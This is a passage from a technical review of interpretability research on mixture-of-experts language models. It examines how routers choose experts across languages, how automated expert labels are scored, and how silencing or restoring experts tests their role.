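Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, computed the divergence in Qwen3-30B-A3B from selection counts, without the entropy correction, and again found the most similar routing in the middle layers. An uncorrected divergence tends to grow as routing concentrates, so the initial fall in divergence is probably real too. The study's texts came from the reading test Belebele, which uses FLORES passages, so it checks the measure but not the choice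 of text. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, also found that only 3 of the 16 middle layers they examined in this model separated languages, although they measured at a single token position.

The differences in the early and late layers are hard to interpret, because a translation changes the script and the tokenization along with the language. The similarity in the middle layers is more informative, since English and Chinese share almost no vocabulary. It could arise because the routers respond to the content of the passage, or because they use the same experts for most text in either language. Comparing each Chinese passage with an unrelated English one would help separate these explanations. If routing diverged just as little between unrelated passages, the low divergence between translations would not be evidence that the routers respond to content.

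### Does routing like English help?

Bandarkar and colleagues also compared the divergence with each language's accuracy on Belebele. In the middle layers, languages with higher accuracy had routing closer to that of English. The correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. With 12 languages, a correlation must reach about 0.58 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the result for gpt-oss-20b is weak. More training text in a language may also lead to both higher accuracy and more English-like routing, without one causing the other.

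To test for a causal link, the researchers promoted certain experts while the model solved problems from MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. They chose middle-layer experts that ran much more often on English mathematics problems than on FLORES passages (at least 30 percentage points more often in Qwen3). In Qwen3 and Phi-3.5-MoE, they added half a standard deviation of the layer's logits to each chosen expert's logit. In gpt-oss-20b, they raised each chosen expert's logit to the layer's maximum. The middle columns average results over ten languages, with 250 problems each.

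| Model | Experts promoted | Other languages, before | Other languages, after | English, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% | 78.0% | 95.2%, 94.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% | 58.9% | 88.0%, 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% | 71.5% | 89.6%, 89.2% |

Average gains on medical questions were smaller, at 0.7 to 1.0 points. Scores on the mathematics test did not improve in English, which fits the idea that the model already uses these experts for English prompts when they help.

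Results for single languages are much less certain. The paper's opening illustration shows Qwen3's accuracy in Bengali rising from 77.6% to 82.4%, but its results table shows a rise from 77.6% to 79.6%. On 250 problems, these gains are 12 and 5 additional correct answers. The standard error of one such accuracy is about 2.6 points, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. Qwen3 improved in eight of the ten languages, but its accuracy in Thai fell by 4.4 points.

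The researchers report that the gains are statistically significant across languages. They tuned the selection threshold and the strength of the intervention for each model, and if they used the test problems for this, the gains are somewhat inflated. Promoting experts slightly outside the middle layers reduced accuracy. The experiment supports the conclusion that some experts used for mathematics in English can help with mathematics in other languages, but it doesn't establish that English-like routing generally improves performance.

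### From a changed layer to a named expert

Changing a word also affects the state of every later token, because attention carries information about the word forward. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that such effects can reach the end of a long answer (*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, 2026). They sampled many solutions to competition problems and compared the routing at points where the model was about to produce the same token. At the end-of-message token in a Qwen model, fewer than 5% of the nearest neighbours in routing came from a different problem. Just before the final answer in a gpt-oss model, the routing separated low, medium and high reasoning effort with less than 1% mixing.

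In these comparisons, the next token was the same but the preceding text differed. A difference in routing at a later word can therefore reflect the property the researcher changed or any other difference the change caused.

Overlap scores also don't show which experts changed. If DeepSeek-R1 loses an average of half a shared expert per pair, one particular expert may be dropping out in half of the pairs, or each of the 256 experts may be dropping out about once in 512 pairs, and no expert has a notable role. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to compare each expert's logit within every pair. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so about 307 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance, and any candidate needs confirmation on new pairs.

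Even a confirmed expert may respond to many things outside the tested contrast. Chen and colleagues call an expert exclusive to a language if that language dominates its selection rates among the languages studied. When they blocked the experts exclusive to Swahili in the early layers of Qwen3, Swahili accuracy on MGSM fell from 54.8% to 6.8%, while the other seven languages lost 1.6 points on average. These experts matter for Swahili, but they may matter just as much for Zulu, or for any text that the tokenizer splits into unusual fragments. A comparison among a few languages cannot rule that out.

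A prompt pair that varies one feature doesn't test the other features that predict an expert's selection, and those can differ in meaning. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 SAE features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. These fell into an average of 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. An expert with a single coherent subject would have 1. The study allowed each feature to count for only one expert, which may have split up some related features and raised the average.

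### The same edit without the concept

An edit that introduces a concept always introduces something else, even if only a different word. The prompt pairs about self-reference in *Expert 114* have this problem. The remedy is to make the same edit in a text where it does not introduce the concept and subtract the change it causes there.

Changing two things at once can reverse a result. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examines whether the experts that a router selects add more new information, in a geometric sense, than control experts with a similar load. When both the expert and the higher-ranked experts alongside it changed, the controls added more in all 39 comparisons of lower-ranked experts, but when the higher-ranked experts stayed fixed, the selected expert added more in all 39.

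The control for a concept takes four prompts. Suppose a researcher suspects that an expert detects death. Changing "ball" to "bucket" in "The farmer kicked the ball." produces an idiom for dying. The same change in "The farmer painted the ball." adds a bucket without any reference to death. All four sentences end in a full stop, so the researcher can compare the expert's logit there, relative to the layer's average. The logits below are invented, and the expert runs if its logit is above 1.0.

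| | "ball" | "bucket" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kicked" | 0.5 | 1.1 | +0.6 |
| "painted" | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

The logits show no effect of the idiom beyond the separate effects of "kicked" and "bucket". "Bucket" raises the expert's score by 0.6 in both rows, so the difference between the two changes, which is the part attributable to the idiom, is zero. "Kicked" also raises the score a little, and the two words together take it over the threshold. The expert would probably also run on a sentence in which the farmer kicked a real bucket across the yard. It looks like a detector of death if only the "kicked" sentences are compared, or if only selections are logged for all four sentences, because the idiom is the only one of the four on which it runs.

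## Testing written labels by predicting routing

A label such as "closes brackets in LaTeX" is a hypothesis about an expert, and a researcher can test it by using it to predict routing in passages that weren't used to write it. Usually one language model, the explainer, reads passages in which the tokens routed to the expert are marked and writes the label. A second model, the scorer, reads the label and decides which new passages fit it. The researcher then compares these decisions with the routing log.

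The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the scorer's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of the expert's passages that get a yes). A scorer that ignores the label and always answers yes has a recall of 1, and its precision equals p, the share of test passages on which the expert ran. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p).

Always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67 if half the passages are positive and 0.26 if 15% are. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore worse than always answering yes in a balanced test, but nearly twice as high in a test with 15% positives. Two studies from 2026 used these two rates and reached almost opposite conclusions about what experts are.

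### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues argue that one sentence can describe a whole expert, and they start by examining its neurons. Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They then picked the k neurons in an expert, or in the single feed-forward network of a dense layer, whose average activation differed most between the two halves, and trained a linear classifier on only those neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is mostly dedicated to the concept, whereas a classifier that keeps improving as k grows indicates that the concept is spread over many neurons.

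The comparison covered 58 concepts in six MoE and six dense models, with k between 1 and 64 neurons. Sixteen concepts were parts of speech, 12 came from LaTeX, 20 came from program code, and 10 concerned the look of the text, such as capital letters. The MoE models scored higher in nearly every comparison. The gap was widest at k = 1, where a single neuron was often almost perfect. OLMoE even beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token.

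The comparison somewhat favors the MoE models, though. For each concept, the researchers report the best layer, and they judge an MoE layer by its best expert. OLMoE has 1,024 experts with about a million neurons in total, while the dense OLMo-1B has 16 networks with 131,000. The best result from a larger pool tends to be better, even when the typical neuron is no better.

The researchers also kept only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert, to study the concept as it appears inside the expert. This can upset the balance between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. Suppose an expert runs on 50% of the verbs in a balanced sample and 5% of the other words. Of the tokens that remain, 91% are verbs, so a classifier that always answers "verb" has an F1 of 0.95 without reading any neuron. The filter also leaves an average OLMoE expert with only about 625 of the 5,000 tokens,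 and an average Qwen3-30B-A3B expert with half as many. With so few tokens, the best score out of thousands is more likely to be high by chance. Part of the reported trend, in which neurons become cleaner as routing becomes sparser, may come from this filtering. The probes do show that the router and a single neuron together can isolate many concepts almost perfectly.

### Labels from an expert's strongest outputs

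Herbst and colleagues infer that an expert's total output should amount to one task, since its neurons are mostly single-concept and the router is selective. To label that task, they first had to choose which passages to show the explainer. Since a selected expert can still add almost nothing to the residual stream, they ranked tokens by the gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector, gᵢ‖yᵢ‖. A token with gate weight 0.1 and output length 30 scores 3, so it outranks one with gate weight 0.4 and output length 5, which scores 2. Each passage gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

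The test used each expert's top 40 passages from a pool of about 62,500, each 32 tokens long. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview served as both explainer and scorer. The explainer received 20 of the 40 passages, along with the three tokens that the expert's output promoted most at its peaks according to the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output vocabulary matrix. It then had to describe the expert's role in 3 to 12 words. The scorer judged 10 other passages from the expert's top 40, mixed with 10 top passages from other experts in the same layer.

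In this way the study labelled about 1,100 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. The label for expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, about closing mathematical environments in LaTeX, scored 1.0. Always answering yes would score 0.67, so most labels carry information.

The five failures the paper examines mostly come from labels that were too narrow. In 11 of the 20 passages shown for expert 5 in OLMoE's layer 11, the expert ran on the "i" of "i.e.", and the explainer labelled it as completing abbreviations. But the expert also ran on "An" before "swers" and "j" before "ungle". With this label, the scorer produced no false positives but recognised only 30% of the expert's passages, for an F1 of 0.46. In a balanced test, a label with perfect precision has to cover half of the expert's passages to match the F1 of a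 scorer that always answers yes.

A high score doesn't require a distinctive label either. In layer 4 of ERNIE, experts 5, 32, 38 and 60 all have labels about the middles of words in proper nouns and technical terms. Some labels also join things with no evident connection. The label for expert 6 in layer 15 covers both the preposition "for" and digits in mathematical expressions, so some experts look polysemantic even in their strongest passages.

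Herbst and colleagues connect high scores with sparse routing, and describe ERNIE as a denser model whose experts must balance several features. But by their count, ERNIE runs 6 of 66 experts per token, a smaller share than OLMoE's 8 of 64. Three models are also too few to establish the trend.

### From the label back to the expert

Researchers can also test a label on new texts written from it. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, Herbst and colleagues had Gemini write 20 short texts from the label alone, then checked the texts by hand. Every text had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. One text for a label about role-playing games was "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", with "mana" as the target. They then ranked the layer's experts by direct logit attribution, an estimate of how much each expert's output adds to the target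 word's score.

In most cases the labelled expert was among the top eight contributors, but OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token, so this shows only that the router selected it. Ranking first would be much stronger evidence that the expert promotes the target. On texts written for other experts in the layer, the labelled expert was inactive in 80% of cases, but an average OLMoE expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens.

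The contrast between matched and unmatched texts is still evidence that the labels describe something that leads the router to choose these experts. It doesn't show what else leads the router to choose them, because every matched text started from the label. The researchers changed nothing inside the model, so this is evidence of attribution only, though they call it causal.

They also compared the tokens that the router sent to each expert with the tokens that the expert's output promoted. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters and, for each of the two sets of tokens, measured how far the expert's mix of clusters differed from the layer's average. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here is at most 1. The table gives the results for three OLMoE experts, using 5,000 clusters.

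| Expert | Subject of its label | Divergence of tokens received | Divergence of tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX environments | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Asian and African names | 0.176 | 0.130 |

Expert 59 received mostly connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into", but it promoted words such as "raid" and "spell". A table of its most frequent input tokens would not have shown the words it promoted. The measure counts tokens without their context, so it doesn't show whether the "and" tokens came mainly from texts about games.

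In OLMoE's late layers, the divergence of promoted tokens was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts there specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than broad domains. This inference is weak because splitting a cluster can never lower the divergence. Finer clusters will therefore give a higher value for almost any expert. A low value with 10 clusters would count against broad domains if those clusters were domains, but the only cluster the paper shows consists of word stems. The labels are better evidence for the conclusion, since many describe an operation, such as closing a bracket. However, the label for expert 3 in OLMoE's layer 4, about patents and legal citations, reads much more like a domain.

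### The superposed specialisation hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues propose the superposed specialisation hypothesis, that an expert handles a collection of narrow and unrelated "micro-domains". They call the common view, that each expert handles one coherent domain, the domain specialisation hypothesis.

One argument for a single expert handling unrelated features is that features interfere less when they rarely occur together, as in toy models of superposition. For example, recipes seldom contain instructions to a C compiler, so one expert can handle both with little conflict.

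The other argument concerns load balancing. In gpt-oss-20b, it would take about 125 micro-domains, each making up 0.1% of all text, to fill one expert's equal share.

Load balancing can explain why an expert handles many micro-domains, but not why they would be unrelated, since 125 kinds of cooking text would fill the quota equally well. The interference argument is a reason to expect unrelated micro-domains, but a linear router tends to send similar states to similar experts, and related features may need the same processing. Measurements are needed to determine which of these pressures is stronger.

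The main measurement is the cluster test from the previous section, which found that an expert's 20 most predictive SAE features fall into about 11 groups. Features from a single domain would fall into 1. Lasy and colleagues formed the groups by k-means clustering of text embeddings, vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together. The comparison figure for random features assumes 50 clusters of equal size, so 20 features would fall into 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 of them on average.

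Both comparison figures depend on that choice. If five of the 50 clusters held 10% of the features each and the other 45 shared the rest evenly, random features would fall into an average of only 13.4 clusters, and the experts would look closer to random. With 20 equal clusters, the average would be 12.8. The prediction of 1 for a single domain is very strict, because dividing all features into 50 clusters could easily split program code among several.

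The test makes it unlikely that each expert has one narrow subject. It is less informative about whether experts specialize in tasks, because a feature for closing brackets in Python and one for closing them in LaTeX may land in different clusters, although an expert could do the same job for both. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that experts may group inputs that need similar processing even when their meanings differ. That would fit quite well with the task specialists that Herbst and colleagues describe.

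### Building a label from features

If an expert covers many unrelated things, a sample chosen by any single ranking will miss most of them. Lasy and colleagues therefore built their labelling method, RouterInterp, around SAE features. It has three stages:

1. **Select features.** For every token, calculate the expert's margin, which is its logit minus the k-th highest logit among the other experts. In the toy layer with logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0 and k = 2, expert 2's margin is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1. Gradients give an estimate of how much each active feature adds to the margin. The method favours features that add more on tokens where the expert runs than on other tokens. It assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the top 45 per expert.
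2. **Collect examples.** For each feature, find passages in which the feature is active and the expert runs, and passages in which the feature is active but the expert does not run.
3. **Write the description.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads these examples grouped by feature. It merges groups that show the same pattern and describes the others separately.

Because the margin is a difference between two logits, any vector that all the router rows share cancels out. The researchers also tried selecting features by the cosine similarity between each feature's SAE direction and the router row. For small feature sets, this predicted routing less well, as expected from the difference between filters and patterns.

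The resulting labels are long lists. The researchers chose expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b at random, and its label covers words for injuries such as "bruised", code and other structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert's label combines C and C++ preprocessor directives (instructions to the compiler) with spices and herbs.

To test the labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert. Positives could be any passages in which the expert ran, not just those with its strongest outputs. The table gives the average F1 for two of the models' labelling methods and for a simple lookup that predicts selection if a marked token is among the expert's 100 most frequent.

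| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Strongest outputs, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Lookup of frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Labels from strongest outputs did particularly badly on OLMoE, where 19% of them were so narrow that they scored zero. Length may explain some of the difference between the methods. Herbst and colleagues limited the explainer to 12 words, while an SAE-based label can run to a paragraph, and the scorer's instructions allowed an explanation to contain many unrelated patterns joined by "or". Going from 25 to 45 features lengthened the labels by about 90 tokens and raised F1 by about 0.03. A comparison at equal length would show how much the features contribute.

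The scorer's ratings of the text, at least, seem sensible. On 150 passages, they agreed with human ratings 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time.

### Why the headline gain changes

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Lasy and colleagues report about 65% higher "detection accuracy" than earlier methods based on token statistics. The figure comes from the ratio of two F1 scores on gpt-oss-20b (0.492 / 0.299 = 1.65). Their ICML 2026 poster abstract gives 57% for the same comparison. Another ICML listing and an earlier ICLR abstract give 77%, but compare against "prior methods" generally.

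None of these versions explains the change. The different wording suggests that the comparison method may have changed, but a change of layers or examples could also account for it. In the October results, the gain over token lookup is 80% in layer 4 and 42% in layer 20. Using only layers 4 and 8 would give 75%, and using only layers 12, 16 and 20 would give 58%. A small change in the lookup's score also changes the percentage a lot, because the lookup scores hardly better than always answering yes. The gain over the method of Herbst and colleagues on gpt-oss-20b is only 28%.

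### How much depends on the sparse autoencoder

An SAE-based label can only mention features the SAE has learned. In gpt-oss-20b, the SAE reconstructs layer 16 worst, leaving 19% of the variance unexplained. A probe on the SAE features predicted that layer's expert selections with an F1 of 0.44, while a probe on an equal number of the state's raw coordinates reached 0.56. In the other four layers tested, the SAE features did better than the raw coordinates, with F1 scores between 0.57 and 0.79.

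Yet the written labels for layer 16 scored 0.516, above the model's average. Lasy and colleagues suggest that writing and scoring the labels can obscure how good the SAE is. A good label score therefore does not guarantee that the underlying features capture what the router uses. The SAEs also read the residual stream before the layer's attention step, while the router reads it afterwards, so the features leave out whatever that step adds.

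A different SAE might also give a different list. Herbst and colleagues, who avoid SAEs, cite research showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If one SAE has a single feature for injuries and another has separate features for bruises, burns and fractures, the same expert will seem to have more micro-domains with the second.

When Lasy and colleagues let the probe use only one active feature per token, its F1 was between 0.09 and 0.28 in the five layers, compared with 0.44 to 0.79 when it could use up to 128. They take this as evidence that experts respond to several distinct concepts. But a single concept may be divided among many SAE features, and needing many features to predict one decision on one token is different from an expert responding to bruises on one token and diodes on another.

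### Peak outputs and ordinary selections

Lasy and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with those of Herbst and colleagues. One reason is the base rate, whose effect can be estimated because recall and the false alarm rate (the share of negative passages that get a yes answer) don't depend on the mix of positive and negative passages.

With 15 positives, a recall of 0.64 means 9.6 correct yes answers. If precision is 0.47, there are also 10.8 wrong yes answers among the 85 negatives, a false-alarm rate of about 13%. In a balanced test, F1 equals 2R / (R + A + 1), where R is recall and A is the false-alarm rate, so F1 would be 0.72. The table applies this calculation to three kinds of label for gpt-oss-20b. The last column is approximate because it treats average precision and recall as those of one typical expert.

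| Evidence shown to the explainer | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Reported F1, 15% positive | Estimated F1, 50% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages grouped by SAE feature | 0.47 | 0.64 | 13% | 0.495 | 0.72 |
| Ungrouped passages | 0.30 | 0.81 | 33% | 0.417 | 0.76 |
| Frequent pairs of tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 16% | 0.417 | 0.67 |

The ranking of the methods changes with the base rate. Labels written from ungrouped passages are broad and produce many false alarms. These barely lower F1 when negatives are few, so the ungrouped labels would probably score highest on a balanced test. Recall minus the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the base rate, and it is zero for a scorer that always answers yes. It is 0.51 for the SAE-based labels and 0.48 for the ungrouped ones, a much smaller lead than in the reported F1 scores.

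The base rate can't explain the whole disagreement, because even the SAE-based labels would reach only about 0.72 in a balanced test, while most labels in the other study scored above 0.8. The scoring rules also differed, with Herbst and colleagues accepting a rough fit and Lasy and colleagues requiring a match in context. Probably the most important difference is that one study tested labels on an expert's strongest outputs and the other on its selections in general.

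Even the harder test is easier than predicting the routing of each token, because its negative passages are ones in which the expert never runs. If an expert ran independently on one token in eight, it would run at least once in 98.6% of 32-token passages. Real selections are clustered, so passages without the expert are more common than that, but they are probably still unusual. A scorer can do well by recognising them as a different kind of text, even if it cannot tell which words in an ordinary passage the expert will process.

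Both studies can be right about the same expert. Suppose that writing about role-playing games makes up 0.5% of the tokens in a text collection, and that expert 59 has an average load and runs on all of them. Those tokens are 4% of the expert's selections. A label about games could fit all 40 of the expert's strongest passages and still have a recall of about 4% on selections drawn at random, which would make it nearly useless for predicting when the router chooses the expert.

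The other 96% of selections are harder to interpret. They could be further micro-domains in which the expert contributes just as much, as Lasy and colleagues would expect, or tokens that the expert receives largely because of load balancing and barely changes. The sizes of the outputs would help to decide. For the game tokens to supply half of the expert's total output, measured by gᵢ‖yᵢ‖, the average output on them would have to be 24 times as large as on the rest. Neither study reports how an expert's output is divided between tokens that fit its label and those that don't.

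## Changing the routing and watching the output

A routing log records when an expert runs, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. To find out, researchers change something inside the model during a run and measure the effect on its predictions. They mostly use four interventions.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing | Removes an expert's output or stops the router from selecting it | Whether the model needs the expert |
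| Restoring | Corrupts the input, then puts back the output the expert gave on the intact input | Whether that output is enough to repair the prediction |
| Biasing a logit | Adds a number to the expert's router logit | What the expert does where it would not normally run, or with more weight |
| Adding a direction | Adds a vector to the residual stream | How the model responds to more of some feature |

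In the last intervention, a vector added before a router can change both which experts run and what input they receive, so it does not isolate the experts' effect. Suppose the router's rows for experts 1 and 2 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the state is (1, 1.2, 0). The scores are 1 and 1.2, so the router selects expert 2. Adding (0.5, 0, 0) to the state raises expert 1's score to 1.5, and the token goes to expert 1 instead. Adding (0, 0, 5) changes neither score, so expert 2 still runs, but on a different input. Ye and colleagues call this second kind of vector router-blind. It tests the effect of changing the state's content while the selection in that layer stays fixed, though the change may still affect the selection in the next layer.

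### Necessary and sufficient

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that breaking a component tests whether it is necessary, restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other. Suppose two experts promote French words, and either is enough for the correct prediction. Silencing one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but restoring either one in a corrupted run repairs the prediction. If a later layer instead needs both outputs, silencing either expert breaks the prediction, and restoring only one doesn't repair it.

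Language models can partly compensate for a silenced component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up about 70% of the silenced one's contribution, so silencing one component at a time can greatly understate its normal role. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) avoids part of this problem by silencing all the experts identified for a question (up to 25) together. The result then applies to the set, not to any one expert.

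Restoration can also mislead because a late component's clean output already reflects what earlier layers computed from the intact input. Restoring that output may repair the prediction even if the component only passes on a result from those layers.

### Four ways to silence an expert

In the toy layer with logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, the router selects experts 1 and 2 with gate weights of 0.62 and 0.38. To silence expert 1, a researcher has to decide whether another expert takes its place and what happens to its gate weight.

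| Method | Weight of expert 2 | Weight of expert 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the output of expert 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Zero it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reroute and compute new gate weights as usual | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Reroute and use the original softmax probabilities over all experts | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Only the first method keeps the router's decision and removes one output without changing anything else. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares all four methods on the same sets of experts. The table gives the perplexity with the least active half of the experts in every layer silenced.

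| Model | Intact | Zero | Zero and rescale | Reroute as usual | Reroute, original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.00 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 | 45.20 | 16.64 |
| OLMoE | 10.89 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 | 232.77 | 352.42 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.01 | 11.23 | 11.54 | 10.90 | 111.84 |

The extreme values come from changing the scale of the layer's output. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE were trained with selected weights that sum to less than one, so rescaling them to sum to one amplifies the experts relative to the rest of the residual stream. Qwen3's selected weights always sum to one, and using the original probabilities instead shrinks them.

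In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in task accuracy. When they removed half of the experts in four models and rerouted the tokens, accuracy was always higher with the scale used in training. A report that silencing some experts ruined a model's French therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they silenced them.

### Needed for everything or for one thing

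An expert can be necessary without having anything to do with a concept. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 89.6% to 42.4%, while removing randomly chosen experts made almost no difference. The three "super experts" write extremely large values into the residual stream. Later attention layers rely on these values to form attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their meaning.

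The researchers found the same super experts whether they used web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or code. A researcher who silenced one and tested only French could easily mistake it for a French expert. Super experts can also look unimportant in a routing log. Ali and colleagues traced the failure of frequency-based pruning in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to a single super expert.

To show that an expert or a group of experts serves one subject, a researcher has to measure the damage to other subjects as well. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this for Command A+, a model by the company Cohere that runs 8 of 128 routed experts per layer. Before silencing anything, they used routing counts to choose a family of 16 experts for each of Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general knowledge. To count as a module, a family had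 to meet two conditions:

- Silencing it hurt its own subject more than silencing 16 random experts did.
- The worst damage to a related subject was at most a third as large as the damage to its own.

Only the Arabic family passed once the researchers allowed for sampling error. Silencing it raised the loss on Arabic Wikipedia text by 1.80 nats, increasing perplexity from 8.2 to 49. The upper limit for random families was 0.64 nats, and the largest increase in any other language was 0.43 nats. Silencing the Spanish family raised the loss on Spanish by 1.29 nats and on Arabic by 0.43, almost exactly a third as much. The Spanish family had passed clearly on a different collection of text. The mathematics family looked selective when the researchers measured the likelihood of correct solutions, but silencing it also reduced accuracy on general reasoning.

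Like the Swahili experts in Qwen3, the Arabic family may serve untested languages, such as Persian or Urdu, just as well as Arabic. The negative results also have a weakness, because the paper identifies experts only by number. It masks those numbers at every layer, so a family apparently consists of the same 16 numbers in all 32 layers, even though a given number refers to unrelated experts in different layers. Families chosen separately for each layer might have been more selective.

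### Tracing a fact to one expert

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used restoration to look for experts that help a model recall facts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". Record the margin, which is the logit of the true answer ("Virginia") minus that of a false one ("Milan").
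2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and run the prompt again. The margin falls.
3. Repeat the noised run, but replace one MoE layer's output at the last token with its output from the clean run. The resulting rise in the margin is the layer's rescue.
4. In the chosen layer, restore only one expert. Its contribution to a run is the layer's output minus what the output would be without that expert, with the routing and all other gate weights fixed. Add the difference between its clean and noised contributions to the layer's output in the noised run.

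For each model, the researchers used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base they chose expert 69 in layer 44, near the end of the model. On the test facts, restoring the whole layer raised the margin by 0.901, and restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.463, about half as much. The smaller rise multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by 1.6, but restoring the expert never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

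The controls rule out several simple explanations. Expert 69 rescued 0.400 more than other experts that ran on the same token. Its advantage over the active expert with the closest gate weight was 0.459, and still 0.188 with both contributions scaled to the same length. Inserting expert 69's contribution from a different fact lowered the margin by 0.032.

That last control separates the expert's output from its selection. Expert 69 ran at the last token of 116 of the 128 test prompts, so knowing that it ran is almost no help in identifying which fact a prompt concerned. But its output helped only with the matching fact. A researcher using only a routing log could at best have labelled it an expert for the ends of factual prompts.

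The selection rule helped produce this pattern because it was limited to experts that ran on at least half of the first 128 facts, which ruled out any expert that specialised in music genres. Expert 69 may have a specialty, since the average rescue was 1.39 for places of work and 1.07 for countries but 0.02 for genres. However, these averages cover only five to seven facts each, and the average for continents was only 0.29.

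In the experiment, expert 69's clean output was enough to partly restore the preference for the true answer. This does not show that expert 69 is necessary or that it stores any facts, since earlier layers may have retrieved the answer and passed it on.

The same method did not single out an expert in Mixtral, where the evidence favours the pair of active experts over either one alone. The chosen expert in layer 19 rescued only 0.099, which was 0.175 less than the other active expert. Restoring both together rescued 0.303 more than restoring random pairs, but many random pairs contained experts that had not run and so had nothing to restore. Compared only with pairs of experts that had run in the clean or the noised version, the advantage was 0.176.

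### Can routing statistics replace interventions?

Interventions would be less necessary if ordinary routing statistics identified the important experts. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ranked the experts active on a token by one of four general statistics, then compared the increase in loss from silencing the highest-ranked expert with the increase from silencing the lowest-ranked one. The statistics were how often the router selects the expert, the size of its activations, how much those activations vary, and its average gate weight when selected. With five layers in each of the three models, this gave 60 tests of 200 tokens each.

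No statistic predicted which expert mattered more, by the researchers' criteria. Cohen's d, here the average difference in loss divided by the standard deviation of the differences, stayed below 0.23. (The abstract of *From Observation to Intervention* on the ICML conference site gives 0.17.) As a control, the researchers ranked experts by their gate weight on the particular token. One of the 15 tests of this ranking showed a significant effect, with a d of 0.231 in the last layer of OLMoE.

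The null result and the control differ less than it appears. The largest of the 60 effects was 0.222, almost the same size as the control's. The researchers dismissed it because a second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gave p = 0.036, which missed the corrected threshold. But the control's Wilcoxon result, p = 0.019, also missed its own threshold of 0.01. If the same rule were applied to the control, none of the effects would be significant, including the control's.

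Of the 60 effects, 44 are positive, so they also don't look like pure noise. For activation size, 14 of 15 are positive, with an average of about 0.06. An effect had to reach roughly 0.22 to pass, so the study would almost always have missed one of 0.1. Some statistics are therefore quite likely related to importance, but the relation would be too weak to use for identifying which expert matters on a given token.

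Redundancy is one reason. In the tested layers of OLMoE between 0 and 9, silencing seven of a token's eight experts in a layer raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats. In the last layer, it raised the average loss by 0.431 nats, mostly because of large losses on a few tokens.

This means that a label built from observation can perfectly describe the tokens routed to an expert even if the model predicts those tokens almost as well without that expert. However, the study did not test labels. It measured experts' general behaviour, and an expert may matter more on the particular tokens its label describes.

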